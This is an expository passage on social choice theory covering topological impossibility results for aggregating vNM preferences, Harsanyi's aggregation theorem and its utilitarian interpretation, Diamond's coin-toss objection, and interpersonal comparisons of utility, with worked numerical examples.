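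Admitting people with lexicographic preferences does not weaken Arrow's result either. However such a person ranks two lotteries p and q, someone with vNM preferences could rank them the same way. Under IIA, the group must therefore rank p and q as it would if all its members had vNM preferences. By Le Breton's theorem, one person decides the ranking in that case, so the same person must decide it when some members have lexicographic preferences.

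### A group that satisfies the axiom itself

Requiring the group's preferences to be continuous makes the dictator more powerful. In Le Breton's and Mongin's theorems, the group follows the dictator's strict preferences between lotteries, but the theorems don't specify what the group prefers when the dictator is indifferent.

Suppose a group consists of persons 1 and 2, person 1 is the dictator, and the group has vNM preferences. Person 1 prefers b to a gamble on a and c if the chance of a is below 90 per cent, and prefers the gamble if the chance is above 90 per cent. The group has to agree in both cases. By continuity, the group must be indifferent between b and some gamble on a and c, which can only be the gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a. So the group is indifferent exactly where person 1 is, even though person 2 assigns utility 1 to b and only 0.02 to that gamble.

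The same holds for any two lotteries p and q. Write U for the dictator's utility and G for the group's. Suppose that the dictator is indifferent between p and q, so that U(p) = U(q), but the group prefers p, so that G(p) > G(q). Choose two lotteries r and s such that the dictator prefers r to s. Now mix p with a small share ε of s, and mix q with the same share of r. Because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, the advantage of the q mixture for the dictator is

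ε(U(r) − U(s)),

which is positive however small ε is. The advantage of the p mixture for the group is

(1 − ε)(G(p) − G(q)) − ε(G(r) − G(s)),

which is positive if ε is small enough. The dictator then strictly prefers one mixture and the group strictly prefers the other, which contradicts the assumption that the group follows the dictator.

The group must therefore be indifferent whenever the dictator is. It already shares all the dictator's strict preferences, so the two have identical preferences, and G = αU + β for some positive α. The only exception is a dictator who is indifferent between all outcomes, because the group then has no strict preference to follow and could adopt person 2's preferences instead.

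Strong Pareto now fails, because in the group of two, person 1 is indifferent between b and the 90-10 gamble and person 2 strictly prefers b, so strong Pareto requires the group to prefer b. If person 2 broke this tie, the group would have lexicographic preferences, comparing person 1's utility first and person 2's second. No gamble on a and c would then be exactly as good as b for the group. Mongin's conditions, which include strong Pareto, allow this tie-breaking because he doesn't require the group to have vNM preferences. If we add that requirement, no rule satisfies his conditions. If we then replace strong Pareto with weak Pareto, a rule that copies person 1's whole preference satisfies them.

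Group continuity is not to blame for the dictatorship, though. Dropping it lets person 2 decide between b and a gamble with exactly a 90 per cent chance of a, but not if the chance is 90.1 per cent, which is unlikely to satisfy someone who objects to a dictator.

### A rule without jumps

The rule should be continuous for a practical reason. Nobody can measure person 1's 0.9 exactly, and Lauwers (1999) argues in *Topological Social Choice* that a collective decision should not be unduly sensitive to errors in reporting or observing preferences. But continuity of the rule causes trouble even without IIA. Graciela Chichilnisky (1982) proved an impossibility for smooth preferences over a continuous range of options in *Social Aggregation Rules and Continuity*, and she then extended it to vNM utilities.

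She proves that, for vNM utilities over a finite set of at least three outcomes, no continuous rule meets two further conditions.

- Anonymity. Exchanging the members' preferences among them makes no difference to the group's preference.
- Unanimity. If all members have exactly the same preferences over all lotteries, the group has those preferences too.

Unanimity is weaker than Pareto, since it applies only when the members agree about everything. The rule may also use everyone's full vNM preferences when it compares any two options, so Samuelson's opponents can't complain, as they could about IIA, that the rule has to ignore relevant information.

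With three outcomes a, b and c, the lotteries form a triangle, and each vNM preference except total indifference corresponds to the direction in which the lotteries get better. These preferences therefore form a circle. Chichilnisky gives each one a unique set of utilities by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. A trip round the circle then passes through all six strict orders, as follows.

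| Position | Order | Number for a | Number for b | Number for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | a, b, c | 1 | rises from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | b, a, c | falls from 1 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | b, c, a | 0 | 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| 3 to 4 | c, b, a | 0 | falls from 1 to 0 | 1 |
| 4 to 5 | c, a, b | rises from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to 6 | a, c, b | 1 | 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |

Position 6 is the same as position 0, where a is best and b and c tie for worst. Person 1 is at 0.9, person 2 at 2.2 and person 3 at 4.4.

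Averaging people's positions treats people alike and respects unanimity, but it gives very bad results near position 0. Someone at 0.1 assigns 1 to a, 0.1 to b and 0 to c, while someone at 5.9 assigns the same numbers with b and c exchanged. They are close neighbours who both think a is much the best, but the average of their positions is 3, where a is worst and b and c tie for best. If the person at 0.1 moves back past 0 to 5.9, the group's position jumps from 3 to 5.9.

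Adding the numbers works better there, but when people have opposite preferences, a small change in one person's numbers can reverse the group's preference. Person 1's numbers are 1, 0.9 and 0, so somebody with the opposite preferences has 0, 0.1 and 1, and every outcome totals 1. Raising the second person's number for b to 0.11 puts b first, and lowering it to 0.09 puts b last, with the other two outcomes tied in both cases.

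### Why every such rule must jump

The proof for two people works by counting laps of the circle. *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?* (Wu-Hsiung Huang, 2009) sketches a version that assumes total indifference is separate from the circle, so the group can't move gradually from one to the other. When both people have the same preference on the circle, unanimity puts the group there too. Any two positions on the circle can be reached gradually from such a case, so the group stays on the circle as long as both people do.

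1. Both people start at position 0. Person 1 travels once round the circle while person 2 stays put. By continuity, the group's preference moves without jumping, and it ends where it began. It has therefore made a whole number of laps, n, which may be zero or negative.
2. Person 2 now travels once round while person 1 stays at 0. Because the rule treats them alike, the group again makes n laps, so the total for the two trips is 2n.
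3. Repeat the trips, but let person 2 set off slightly before person 1 has finished, then earlier and earlier until they travel side by side. A small change in the timing changes the group's route only slightly. The number of laps is always whole, so it can't change gradually and must remain 2n.
4. When they travel side by side, they always have the same preference as each other. By unanimity, the group has it too and makes exactly one lap.

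So 2n = 1, which is impossible for a whole number n.

With k people, the same argument gives kn = 1, so the impossibility holds for every group with more than one member. With four outcomes, the preferences form a sphere instead of a circle, and each further outcome adds a dimension. Lauwers gives a general proof that counts how many times one sphere wraps around another.

The theorem doesn't imply that there is a dictator. Lauwers describes a continuous rule for two people that satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator, though it treats the two people differently. The rule represents their preferences as arrows of equal length and takes a weighted sum. Person 2's arrow gets nearly all the weight when the two almost agree, and the weight shifts towards person 1 as they move apart, until person 1 has all of it when they are directly opposed. The sum is never zero, so its direction, which gives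 the group's preference, never jumps.

This difference can be large. In the lap-counting argument, a continuous rule that satisfies Pareto gives one person a count of 1 and everybody else a count of 0. Whatever the others report, that person can produce any group preference by reporting a suitable preference, possibly a false one. Under the rule with the weighted arrows, that person is person 1. *Topological theories of social choice* (Baigent, 2010) includes the existence of such a manipulator among the field's main results. A manipulator has less power than a dictator, because the group need not follow the manipulator's sincere preferences, but few people would consider the arrangement fair.

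### When a continuous rule does exist

Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal showed that, for a large class of preference spaces, continuous rules satisfying anonymity and unanimity exist for every number of people exactly when the space is contractible, which means that one can shrink it gradually to a single point without leaving it. A line and a solid disc are contractible, but a circle is not, because of the hole in the middle. Weinberger (2002), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, strengthened the negative half of this result for spaces equivalent in shape to a finite assembly of simple pieces, showing that if such a space is not contractible, it has no such rule for any number of people above one.

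This suggests restricting the preferences that people may have. If nobody is at position 3, where a is worst and b and c tie for best, the circle becomes a line, and averaging positions along it is continuous. But the resulting rule can rank an outcome best when everyone thinks it is the worst. Suppose two people are just on either side of the missing point, at 2.9 and −2.9 measured along the line from position 0. Both rank a worst, but their average position is 0, so the group ranks a best. Unanimity doesn't exclude this because the two people disagree slightly about b and c. Contractibility guarantees that some rule satisfies Chichilnisky's conditions, but those conditions are too weak to ensure that the rule is sensible. Averaging works much better if everyone ranks a first, perhaps tied with another outcome, but such a group has already agreed on its choice among sure outcomes.

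With infinitely many outcomes, no restriction is necessary. Chichilnisky shows that the preferences other than total indifference then form a contractible space, equivalent to a sphere with infinitely many dimensions. A finite-dimensional sphere has a hole that prevents it from being contracted, but an infinite-dimensional one always has further directions in which to move. One can even stretch it continuously onto a flat space. Her rule moves everybody's preferences to this flat space, averages them there and moves the result back. The rule is continuous and satisfies anonymity and unanimity.

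She calls the existence of such rules "not robust". Her theorem for the finite case implies that a rule confined to a finite set of outcomes, however large, can't keep all three properties. She presents the infinite rule as the limit of a sequence of confined rules, all of which violate unanimity and therefore Pareto. A group that considered only the first million outcomes on its list would therefore face the original problem again. The result also depends on her measure of distance between preferences, which gives little weight to outcomes far down the list. She says such a measure is best chosen for its mathematical adequacy. Her rule offers little help in combining real people's preferences, since nothing explains why the average in the flat space should be a good compromise. Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem also holds for infinite lists, because IIA lets them apply the finite case to a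 few outcomes at a time.

### Is total indifference a long way from everything else?

The lap-counting proof would fail if the group's preference could pass through the middle of the circle. The natural preference to put there is total indifference, which is also the result of adding the utilities of two people with directly opposed preferences. Chichilnisky allows the group to be totally indifferent but treats total indifference as an isolated point. Its utilities are 0, 0 and 0, while every other preference has a 1 somewhere, so no other preference is close to it.

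Michel Le Breton and José Ramón Uriarte argued in 1990 that the impossibility depends on the choice of topology, which defines closeness between preferences, and so what counts as a small change, without necessarily measuring distances. As Lauwers recounts, they described a topology in which every preference is close to total indifference. Under this topology, adding people's arrows and declaring a tie when the sum is zero is a continuous rule that satisfies anonymity and unanimity. Greenfield and Zhang (2018) developed this approach further in *Null preference and the resolution of the topological social choice paradox*, although they note that Le Breton and Uriarte had rejected the topology. They add total indifference as a possible preference for the group and show that it occurs exactly at ties. When the possible individual preferences form a circle or a sphere, ties have measure zero,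 so a profile drawn at random from a smooth distribution would almost never be a tie.

But this topology removes the impossibility by exempting ties from the requirement. If everything is close to total indifference, a rule that gives total indifference at some profile counts as continuous there, whatever it does nearby. Person 1's opponent can still reverse the group's preference by changing b from 0.09 to 0.11, so this kind of continuity doesn't protect against measurement errors. The problem remains even if ties are rare, because any sensible rule jumps only at rare profiles, and a small error near one of them can change the group's preference.

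Chichilnisky rejected total indifference as an answer for a different reason. She argues in a footnote that if a continuous rule ever returns total indifference for three people who are not themselves indifferent, it must also do so for some three people whose orders form Condorcet's cycle, which she considers clearly unacceptable. This is unconvincing, because if each person in the cycle gives their middle outcome a utility of 0.5, nothing distinguishes the outcomes, and a tie seems to be the right answer.

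In *Topological Social Choice* (1990), a reply to Le Breton and Uriarte, Baigent and Huang doubt that topology is the right tool at all. (This is P. Huang, not the author of the proof sketch above.) Every rule is continuous in some topology, so a theorem of this kind is only as good as the reasons for its topology. Le Breton and Uriarte had used another topology for their own positive results and defended it by pointing to its popularity in the theory of markets. Baigent and Huang answer that popularity does not justify a topology. They prefer a measure that counts how many comparisons two people disagree about, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell had characterised.

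Their criticism has less force for vNM preferences than for plain rankings. Lauwers points out that when people rank a few distinct candidates, two rankings are either the same or clearly different, so it is natural to treat every ranking as isolated. Every rule is then continuous, and the condition excludes nothing. Continuity becomes a real restriction only because vNM preferences can differ by as little as we like, so the finer information creates a new difficulty here. A related problem can still arise for rankings if we replace continuity with a condition suited to them. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) requires that when people turn some strict preferences into indifference, the group's preference may only weaken accordingly. It shows that no rule can satisfy this and two further conditions if some connected part of the space of permitted rankings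 is not contractible. This result too leaves out total indifference.

Counting disagreements also tends to support Chichilnisky's treatment of total indifference. Two people whose preferences are close together on the circle disagree about only a small share of all pairs of lotteries. But a totally indifferent person disagrees with anyone on the circle about almost every pair, because the person on the circle nearly always has a strict preference. By this measure, total indifference is equally far from every other preference.

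The case for putting total indifference close to everything starts from utilities instead. If we multiply person 1's utilities by a tenth, then by a hundredth, and so on, they approach 0, 0 and 0, but person 1's preferences do not change. *Final Topology for Preference Spaces* (2020) uses this to show that, if small changes in utility always count as small changes in preference, total indifference must be arbitrarily close to every preference. We cannot take the more natural approach of putting only weak preferences close to total indifference, because a vNM preference has no overall strength.

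If the size of the numbers mattered, 0.01, 0.009 and 0 would describe somebody who hardly cared and was close to total indifference in an ordinary sense. The circle would then be filled in, and adding utilities would be continuous. Chichilnisky remarks that numerical utilities present no problem of aggregation. The hole in the circle exists because preferences don't fix the unit of each person's utility, which is also why one person got all the weight in Mongin's proof.

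Huang proposes to let the rule give the group utilities instead of a preference. He proves that some continuous rules of this kind satisfy anonymity and strong Pareto when the options form a continuous range. He argues that the jump occurs only when one discards the size of the group's utilities to obtain a preference, so it has nothing to do with combining people's views. This is correct, though limited, in the example of person 1 and an opponent. The total for b moves only from 0.99 to 1.01, and choosing b rather than a makes almost no difference to the total in either case.

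But the totals measure what is at stake well only if the individual utilities are in suitable units. Huang constructs each person's utility by a fixed formula, based on the size of the set of options the person considers worse. For vNM preferences, the scale from 0 to 1 would play the same role. Both methods set the units by convention, and the conclusion that the two people are nearly tied depends on that convention. If person 1's numbers were ten times as large, the totals would be about 10 for a, 9.1 for b and 1 for c, and a would win clearly.

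## Harsanyi's case that expected utility yields a weighted sum

Adding up utilities is one rule a group might adopt, but nothing so far gives a good way to choose the units. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued that if a group treats risk as von Neumann and Morgenstern recommend, it has to add its members' utilities in some units or other. Economists now call this result his aggregation theorem. It has three assumptions.

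- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms.
- The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
- Pareto indifference holds, so the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

Write U₁, …, Uₙ for the members' vNM utilities and G for the group's. The conclusion is that there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant k such that, for every lottery p,

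G(p) = w₁U₁(p) + … + wₙUₙ(p) + k.

Everyone has to agree on the probabilities in each lottery, and the theorem breaks down if they don't.

A small case shows where the sum comes from. Ann and Bob are both ill, and each cares only about getting treated, which has utility 1 for them, while going without has utility 0. There are four outcomes: both get treated, only Ann does, only Bob does, or neither does. Now compare two coin tosses. One decides between treating both and treating neither, and the other decides between treating only Ann and treating only Bob. Ann has an even chance of treatment either way, and so does Bob, so both are indifferent between the tosses. By Pareto indifference the group is too, and since it has vNM preferences,

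½G(both) + ½G(neither) = ½G(only Ann) + ½G(only Bob).

If we set G(neither) to 0, then G(both) = G(only Ann) + G(only Bob). The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum, in which Ann's weight is G(only Ann) and Bob's is G(only Bob). The group may choose the weights freely, but the value it gives to treating both people must equal their sum.

### The proof for finitely many outcomes

With a finite number of outcomes, the general proof needs only some linear algebra. We write each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and each lottery as a list of probabilities. We get a lottery's expected utility by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Two lists are orthogonal if this operation gives zero.

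1. Take two lotteries p and q, and let d = p − q. The entries of d add up to zero, because the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1. Conversely, any list whose entries add up to zero is a multiple of a difference between two lotteries. We can start from the lottery that gives every outcome the same chance and add a small enough multiple of the list to get another lottery.
2. A member is indifferent between p and q exactly when that member's utility list is orthogonal to d. By Pareto indifference, if all the members' lists are orthogonal to d, then so is G.
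3. The entries of d add up to zero exactly when d is orthogonal to a list of ones. So G is orthogonal to every list that is orthogonal to U₁, …, Uₙ and the list of ones.
4. By a standard fact of linear algebra, G must then be a weighted sum of those n + 1 lists. The weight on the list of ones is the constant k.

Coulhon and Mongin (1989) complain that Harsanyi's 1955 argument "lacked definiteness" and identify a mistake in the version he published in 1977. Others have since proved the theorem rigorously, including for infinite sets of outcomes.

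Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign. For example, a group whose preferences are always the reverse of Ann's is indifferent whenever she is, so it satisfies the condition with a negative weight on her. Strong Pareto excludes this. Suppose Ann prefers p to q and everyone else is indifferent. By the formula, G(p) − G(q) equals Ann's weight times her gain in utility. Strong Pareto requires this difference to be positive, so her weight must be positive.

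Sometimes there is no such pair of lotteries, because one person's utilities depend on the others'. Suppose a third person, Cleo, has a utility that always equals Ann's plus Bob's. Then the sum of all three utilities equals three times Ann's plus three times Bob's minus Cleo's. Mongin and Pivato explain that, in general, strong Pareto guarantees only that we can choose positive weights, since other weights may describe the same group preference.

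### Weights that could be almost anything

The theorem proves that weights exist but doesn't determine them. The three people with Condorcet's cycle are an extreme case. Their utilities for a, b and c were 1, 0.9 and 0 for person 1, 0, 1 and 0.2 for person 2, and 0.4, 0 and 1 for person 3. With weights of 34, 23 and 49, every outcome has a weighted total of 53.6, so adding these weights to any other set doesn't change the group's preferences.

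A group can therefore copy person 1 completely and still seem to give weight to everyone. With weights of 35, 23 and 49, the totals are 54.6 for a, 54.5 for b and 53.6 for c, which is person 1's utility function plus a constant. We can also write every other vNM preference over the three outcomes as a sum with positive weights. Harsanyi's assumptions, even with strong Pareto added, therefore don't restrict this group's vNM preferences at all, because no two different lotteries leave all three people indifferent, and whenever someone prefers one lottery, someone else prefers the other. Pareto indifference is certain to restrict the group only if there are at least two more outcomes than people, as there are for Ann and Bob.

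Even when the weights are unique, they are unique only for a given choice of units. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten, her weight falls to a tenth and the group's preferences stay the same. Harsanyi proposed in 1977 to choose the members' units so that all the weights are equal. This is always possible when the weights are positive, so the resulting equal weights are no evidence that the group treats people equally. Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this choice of units, and they prefer Harsanyi's 1955 view, which accepted that different observers would weight people differently. To say more about the weights, we need a way to put different people's utilities on one scale.

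### One profile and many

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it is about a single profile. Harsanyi doesn't assume IIA, which restricts how the group's preferences may differ between profiles and so excludes nothing when there is only one. If people's preferences change, his theorem applies again to the new profile, possibly with new weights.

The rule that adds utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 illustrates this. When person 1's utility for c rose from 0 to 8/9, rescaling in effect raised person 1's weight from 1 to 9. The group's utility was a weighted sum before and after, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, but the change in weight reversed the group's preference between a and b, which violates IIA.

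Keeping the same weights in every profile would prevent such reversals, but the rule would then violate non-comparability because its totals would depend on the units of each person's utility. By Mongin's impossibility theorem, a group that meets Harsanyi's conditions and strong Pareto in every profile has to give up either IIA or non-comparability, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show which.

Sen complained in 1986 that an argument for utilitarianism ought to fix the weights independently of the utilities that the group adds up. Mongin answered him with a version of the theorem for many profiles. In this version, an aggregation rule takes a list of vNM utility functions and returns a preference over lotteries on at least three outcomes. Mongin assumes that

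- the rule works for every list of vNM utility functions,
- the group's preferences always satisfy the vNM axioms,
- Pareto indifference holds, and
- the rule satisfies Sen's version of IIA, under which the group's ranking of two lotteries depends only on the utilities that people assign to those two.

He proves that the same weights then determine the group's preferences in every profile. The weights are unique up to a common positive factor. Strong Pareto makes them all positive, and they are equal if swapping members' utility functions never changes the group's preferences.

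The proof begins like that of his impossibility theorem, by showing that the group in effect ranks lists of utilities, one per person. Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists in the same proportion, so the group's ranking of the lists also satisfies the vNM axioms. Mongin can therefore apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem again, this time to lists of utilities instead of lotteries. The theorem gives each list a value such that a mixture's value is the average of its lists' values, weighted by their shares in the mixture. The only functions of the lists with this property are weighted sums plus a constant. The weights are the same in every profile because the group's ranking of the lists is the same in every profile.

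### Where the comparisons come from

None of these assumptions is about comparing different people's utilities, yet a rule with fixed weights compares one person's gains with another's losses. Mongin traces the form of the comparison to vNM independence for the group. Once the group ranks lists of utilities, independence is equivalent to the ranking staying the same when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number and a constant, which can differ from person to person, is added to each person's utilities. For example, halving all the numbers in two lists is the same as mixing each list equally with a list of zeros, and by independence this mixing doesn't change how the group ranks the two lists.

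Non-comparability is stronger because it allows a different multiplier for each person. With a common multiplier, the group can still treat one unit of Ann's utility as worth two of Bob's, for example.

It is harder to say which assumption makes comparisons between people possible. The philosopher John Broome thinks it is completeness, which requires the group to be able to rank any two lotteries. The group can then rank two lotteries that differ only in that one is better for Ann and the other is better for Bob. Mongin agrees that the premises hide an assumption that allows such comparisons, but doubts that it comes from any single premise. He points out that the rule takes a list of utility functions as its input, not a list of preferences.

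The choice of input matters most for escaping Arrow's theorem. Under Mongin's assumptions, utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 are a different input from utilities of 10, 9 and 0, and the group may respond differently to them. Brandl and Brandt remark that taking utilities as input significantly weakens IIA. So Mongin's version escapes Arrow's theorem, but only because it assumes that the units of utility mean something, and vNM preferences don't give them that meaning.

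Mongin thinks the theorem works best as an argument against particular combinations of views. For example, it shows that it is inconsistent to accept IIA and strong Pareto, apply the vNM axioms to both individuals and the group, and follow the philosopher John Rawls in judging income distributions by the position of the worst off.

### Dropping continuity

Most of the conclusion still holds if the group's preferences don't satisfy the continuity axiom. Mongin proves that if the group satisfies independence, strong Pareto and IIA, there are weights, none negative and at least one positive, such that the group prefers whichever of two lotteries has the higher weighted sum. But the group doesn't have to be indifferent when the sums are equal. It could follow Ann's preferences and consult Bob's only when she is indifferent, which would give her all the weight. With continuity and strong Pareto,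 everyone's weight must be positive, so there can't be a dictator.

Both the group and its members may have lexicographic preferences. With finitely many outcomes, the same linear algebra shows that Pareto indifference makes each of the group's utilities a weighted sum of all the members' utilities, plus a constant. The members' utilities include those that a member uses only to break ties.

For example, a group might consist of Bob and a person who would accept no risk of c, however small, for any chance of a instead of b. The group could add Bob's utility to this person's first number and use the second number only to break ties. This satisfies strong Pareto. But the group would accept a small risk of c if Bob gained enough, so a group need not share a member's absolute refusal to take a risk.

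### Groups that almost respect unanimity

Real groups may satisfy the Pareto conditions only roughly. Suppose Ann and Bob's group dislikes inequality a little. It assigns 1 to treating both, 0 to treating neither, and 0.45 to treating only Ann or only Bob. The toss between both and neither is then worth 0.5 to the group, and the toss between only Ann and only Bob is worth 0.45. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the tosses, so the group violates Pareto indifference by 0.05. An egalitarian could defend the violation on the grounds that the second toss always leaves one person worse off than the other.

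Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that small violations have small effects. If the group's utilities for two lotteries differ by at most ε whenever all the members are indifferent between them, then the group's utility function is everywhere within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. The converse also holds. In the example, half of Ann's utility plus half of Bob's, minus 0.025, gives 0.975 for both, 0.475 for either one alone and −0.025 for neither, each exactly 0.025 away from the group's utility.

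The bound is half of ε because the constant can split the error. Without the constant, the weighted sum is exactly right for two of the outcomes and 0.05 too high for the other two. Subtracting 0.025 from all four leaves the first two 0.025 too low and the other two 0.025 too high.

A similar result gives nonnegative weights. It requires that whenever every member considers p at least as good as q, the group's utility for p is at most ε lower than for q. With finitely many outcomes, the distance from the group's utility function to the nearest such sum is exactly half the worst violation. Nascimento needs a more elaborate condition to make every weight positive, because adding an approximate version of strong Pareto isn't enough.

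The size of ε means little without the range of the group's utilities, since doubling all of them doubles ε. In one of Nascimento's examples, two people have opposite views about the first of three outcomes, and both are indifferent between the other two. The group cares only about getting the third outcome. The violation is as large as the range of the group's utilities, and no weighted sum is a useful approximation. The theorem also assumes that the group has vNM preferences, so it doesn't cover groups that respect unanimity but treat risk differently.

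### Whether the sum is utilitarian

Harsanyi presented his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should maximise people's total welfare. Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it had much to do with that doctrine. A vNM utility predicts choices among lotteries, and Harsanyi doesn't connect it to any other measure of how well someone's life goes. In Sen's words, "There is no independent concept of individual utilities" that the theorem shows to add up to social welfare.

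Person 1's utilities illustrate the gap. Suppose person 1's welfare is 1 under a, 0.81 under b and 0 under c, but person 1 is cautious and maximises the expected square root of welfare. The vNM utilities are then 1, 0.9 and 0, as before. If everyone chooses this way, a group that adds vNM utilities is adding square roots of welfare. It would prefer two people at welfare 0.5 each, whose utilities sum to about 1.41, to one at 1 and the other at 0, whose utilities sum to 1. A utilitarian would be indifferent, because total welfare is 1 in both cases.

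The economist John Weymark added in 1991 that even the form of a sum depends on an arbitrary choice. The cube of a positive vNM utility ranks lotteries in the same order as the utility itself but doesn't follow the expected utility formula. If we represent people's preferences with these numbers, the group's utility is a sum of the numbers' cube roots, not of the numbers themselves. Mongin and Pivato note that, as with an ordinary sum, the trade-offs the group makes among some of its members still don't depend on how well off the rest are.

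Harsanyi replied that the purpose of estimating people's vNM utilities was to measure how much importance they attach to different outcomes. But choices between lotteries don't establish how much importance people attach to them. If someone prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, their vNM utility rises more between nothing and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. This only restates the choice and doesn't show that the first $500 matters more to them than the second. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already warned in 1957 against inferring importance from vNM utilities, and Mongin wrote in 1994 that the experimental evidence was mostly unfavourable to that inference.

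But the critics had shown only that vNM utility might not measure welfare, and further assumptions could link the two. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take up Sen's demand for an independent concept of utility. They begin with a classical utilitarian who assigns each person a welfare number in each sure outcome and ranks these outcomes by total welfare. The numbers must agree with each person's own ranking of the outcomes but may otherwise differ from the vNM utilities, as 0.81 differs from 0.9. The main assumption is that the utilitarian's ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

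By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking maximises a weighted sum of vNM utilities. If one unit of welfare moves from Bob to Ann, total welfare stays the same, so the utilitarian is indifferent, and the rise in Ann's weighted vNM utility must equal the fall in Bob's. This holds for transfers of any size and from any starting levels of welfare, so each extra unit of welfare must always add the same amount to a given person's vNM utility. Each person's vNM utility is therefore the same as their welfare except for its zero and unit. Any group meeting Harsanyi's conditions thus maximises a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal. The full proof also requires a continuous range of outcomes and enough variety in people's welfare.

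The cautious person 1 doesn't fit the main assumption. Person 1 is indifferent between b and the 90-10 gamble on a and c. If nobody else cares which of the two happens, Pareto indifference requires the utilitarian to be indifferent too. But person 1's expected welfare is 0.9 under the gamble and 0.81 under b, so a utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare would choose the gamble.

Fleurbaey and Mongin don't think any utilitarian would dismiss their assumption as irrelevant, but they accept that someone might reject the vNM axioms or the Pareto condition for the group on their merits. This concession helps Sen's side more than it may seem to, because a utilitarian who thinks people are too cautious with their own welfare has a reason to override even their unanimous preferences about risk. Their argument makes Harsanyi's interpretation coherent, but only for those who think that respecting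 people's preferences over lotteries never conflicts with maximising their total welfare.

### A coin toss between two people

The best-known objection to applying the vNM axioms to a group comes from the economist Peter Diamond. In a version with Ann and Bob, both need a treatment equally, but there is only one and it can't be shared. The group is therefore indifferent between giving it to Ann and to Bob. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. The utilities sum to 1 in every case. Diamond argued in 1967 that the toss is better, because it gives Bob a "fair shake". Robert Strotz had published similar examples from 1958 onwards, and Mark Machina later imagined a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than choose between them.

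Whatever the weights, the value of the toss is always halfway between the values of giving the treatment to Ann and giving it to Bob, so it can never be higher than both. Ann would rather have the treatment for certain and Bob would rather toss for it, so the Pareto conditions don't rule out a group preference for the toss. Someone who prefers the toss has to reject vNM independence for the group, though not necessarily for Ann or Bob.

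Harsanyi first replied, in 1975, that a group's decisions should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, including the vNM axioms. Sen answered that this begs the question, since the example tests whether those standards are right for a group.

Harsanyi also argued that a fair lottery has already taken place, which he called the "great lottery of life". Before we are born, so to speak, each of us has the same chance of being anyone. Someone with an even chance of being Ann or Bob already has an even chance of getting the treatment if it goes to Ann, so a coin toss wouldn't improve the odds. According to Mongin and Pivato, Grant and colleagues replied in 2010 that a chance of being a certain person and a chance of getting a certain outcome needn't satisfy the same axioms. Their distinction seems right here, because Bob already knows that he is Bob, and an imaginary lottery that he has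 lost doesn't give him any chance of treatment now.

A defender of independence could instead redescribe the outcomes, so that Ann getting the treatment after a fair toss counts as a different outcome from Ann getting it outright. The group can then prefer the toss without violating independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two original outcomes. But the vNM axioms require preferences over every lottery on the outcomes, including one in which Ann is certain to get the treatment by winning a fair toss. That lottery is impossible, since a toss she is certain to win isn't fair. Redescription also risks making the axiom trivial, because if how the group reaches an outcome can always count as part of the outcome, no preference about procedures could violate independence.

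## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

By Harsanyi's theorem, a group that treats risk as its members do must use a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, and when members disagree, the group's choice usually depends on them. There are two main ways to set the weights. One is to compare people's gains and losses, for example by judging whether person 2 gains more from b than persons 1 and 3 lose. The other is to put everyone on the same scale by convention, usually from 0 for a person's worst outcome to 1 for their best, without claiming that the difference between them matters equally to everyone.

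By Sen's theorem, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto, IIA and non-comparability has a dictator. Comparing utilities between people gives up non-comparability and can keep IIA, while rescaling each person's utilities gives up IIA and keeps non-comparability.

### Comparing units and comparing levels

People's utilities can be compared by unit or by level, and either comparison can be made without the other. Comparing units means setting one person's gain against another's, as when someone judges that a holiday would do Ann more good than Bob. Comparing levels means judging who is better off overall, as when someone sees that Ann is worse off than Bob.

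Blackorby and Bossert define each kind of comparison by which changes to people's utility numbers must leave the group's ranking unchanged. The entries in the right-hand column below assume weak Pareto and Sen's version of IIA, and do not cover how a rule breaks ties.

| What the group can compare | Changes that must not affect its ranking | Rules that treat everyone alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | A new zero and unit for each person separately | None |
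| Units | One new unit for everyone, and a new zero for each person separately | The sum of utilities |
| Levels | Any increasing function, if it is the same for everyone | The utility of whoever is in a given position, such as worst off |
| Units and levels | One new unit and one new zero for everyone | The sum, rules that favour the worst off, and some others |

In the example of three people, suppose we subtract 1 from each of person 1's utilities, so that a gets 0, b gets −0.1 and c gets −1. Every total falls by 1, so the sum still ranks b first. Before the change, a rule that looks only at the worst-off person gave a three-way tie, since somebody got 0 under each outcome. It now ranks a first, b second and c third, as person 1 does, because nobody is worse off than person 1 under any outcome. Unlike adding utilities, then, this rule requires a judgment about who is better off.

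Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved the main result about units in 1977, according to Roberts's *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006). If a group can compare units and nothing else, a rule that meets Sen's other conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of utilities whenever the sums differ. Much of Mongin's impossibility proof carries over, because the only unit changes he used to derive a weighted sum were ones that everyone shares. One person then got all the weight because non-comparability also required the group to ignore a change in person 2's unit alone. A group that can compare units doesn't have to ignore such a change, so several people can keep positive weights.

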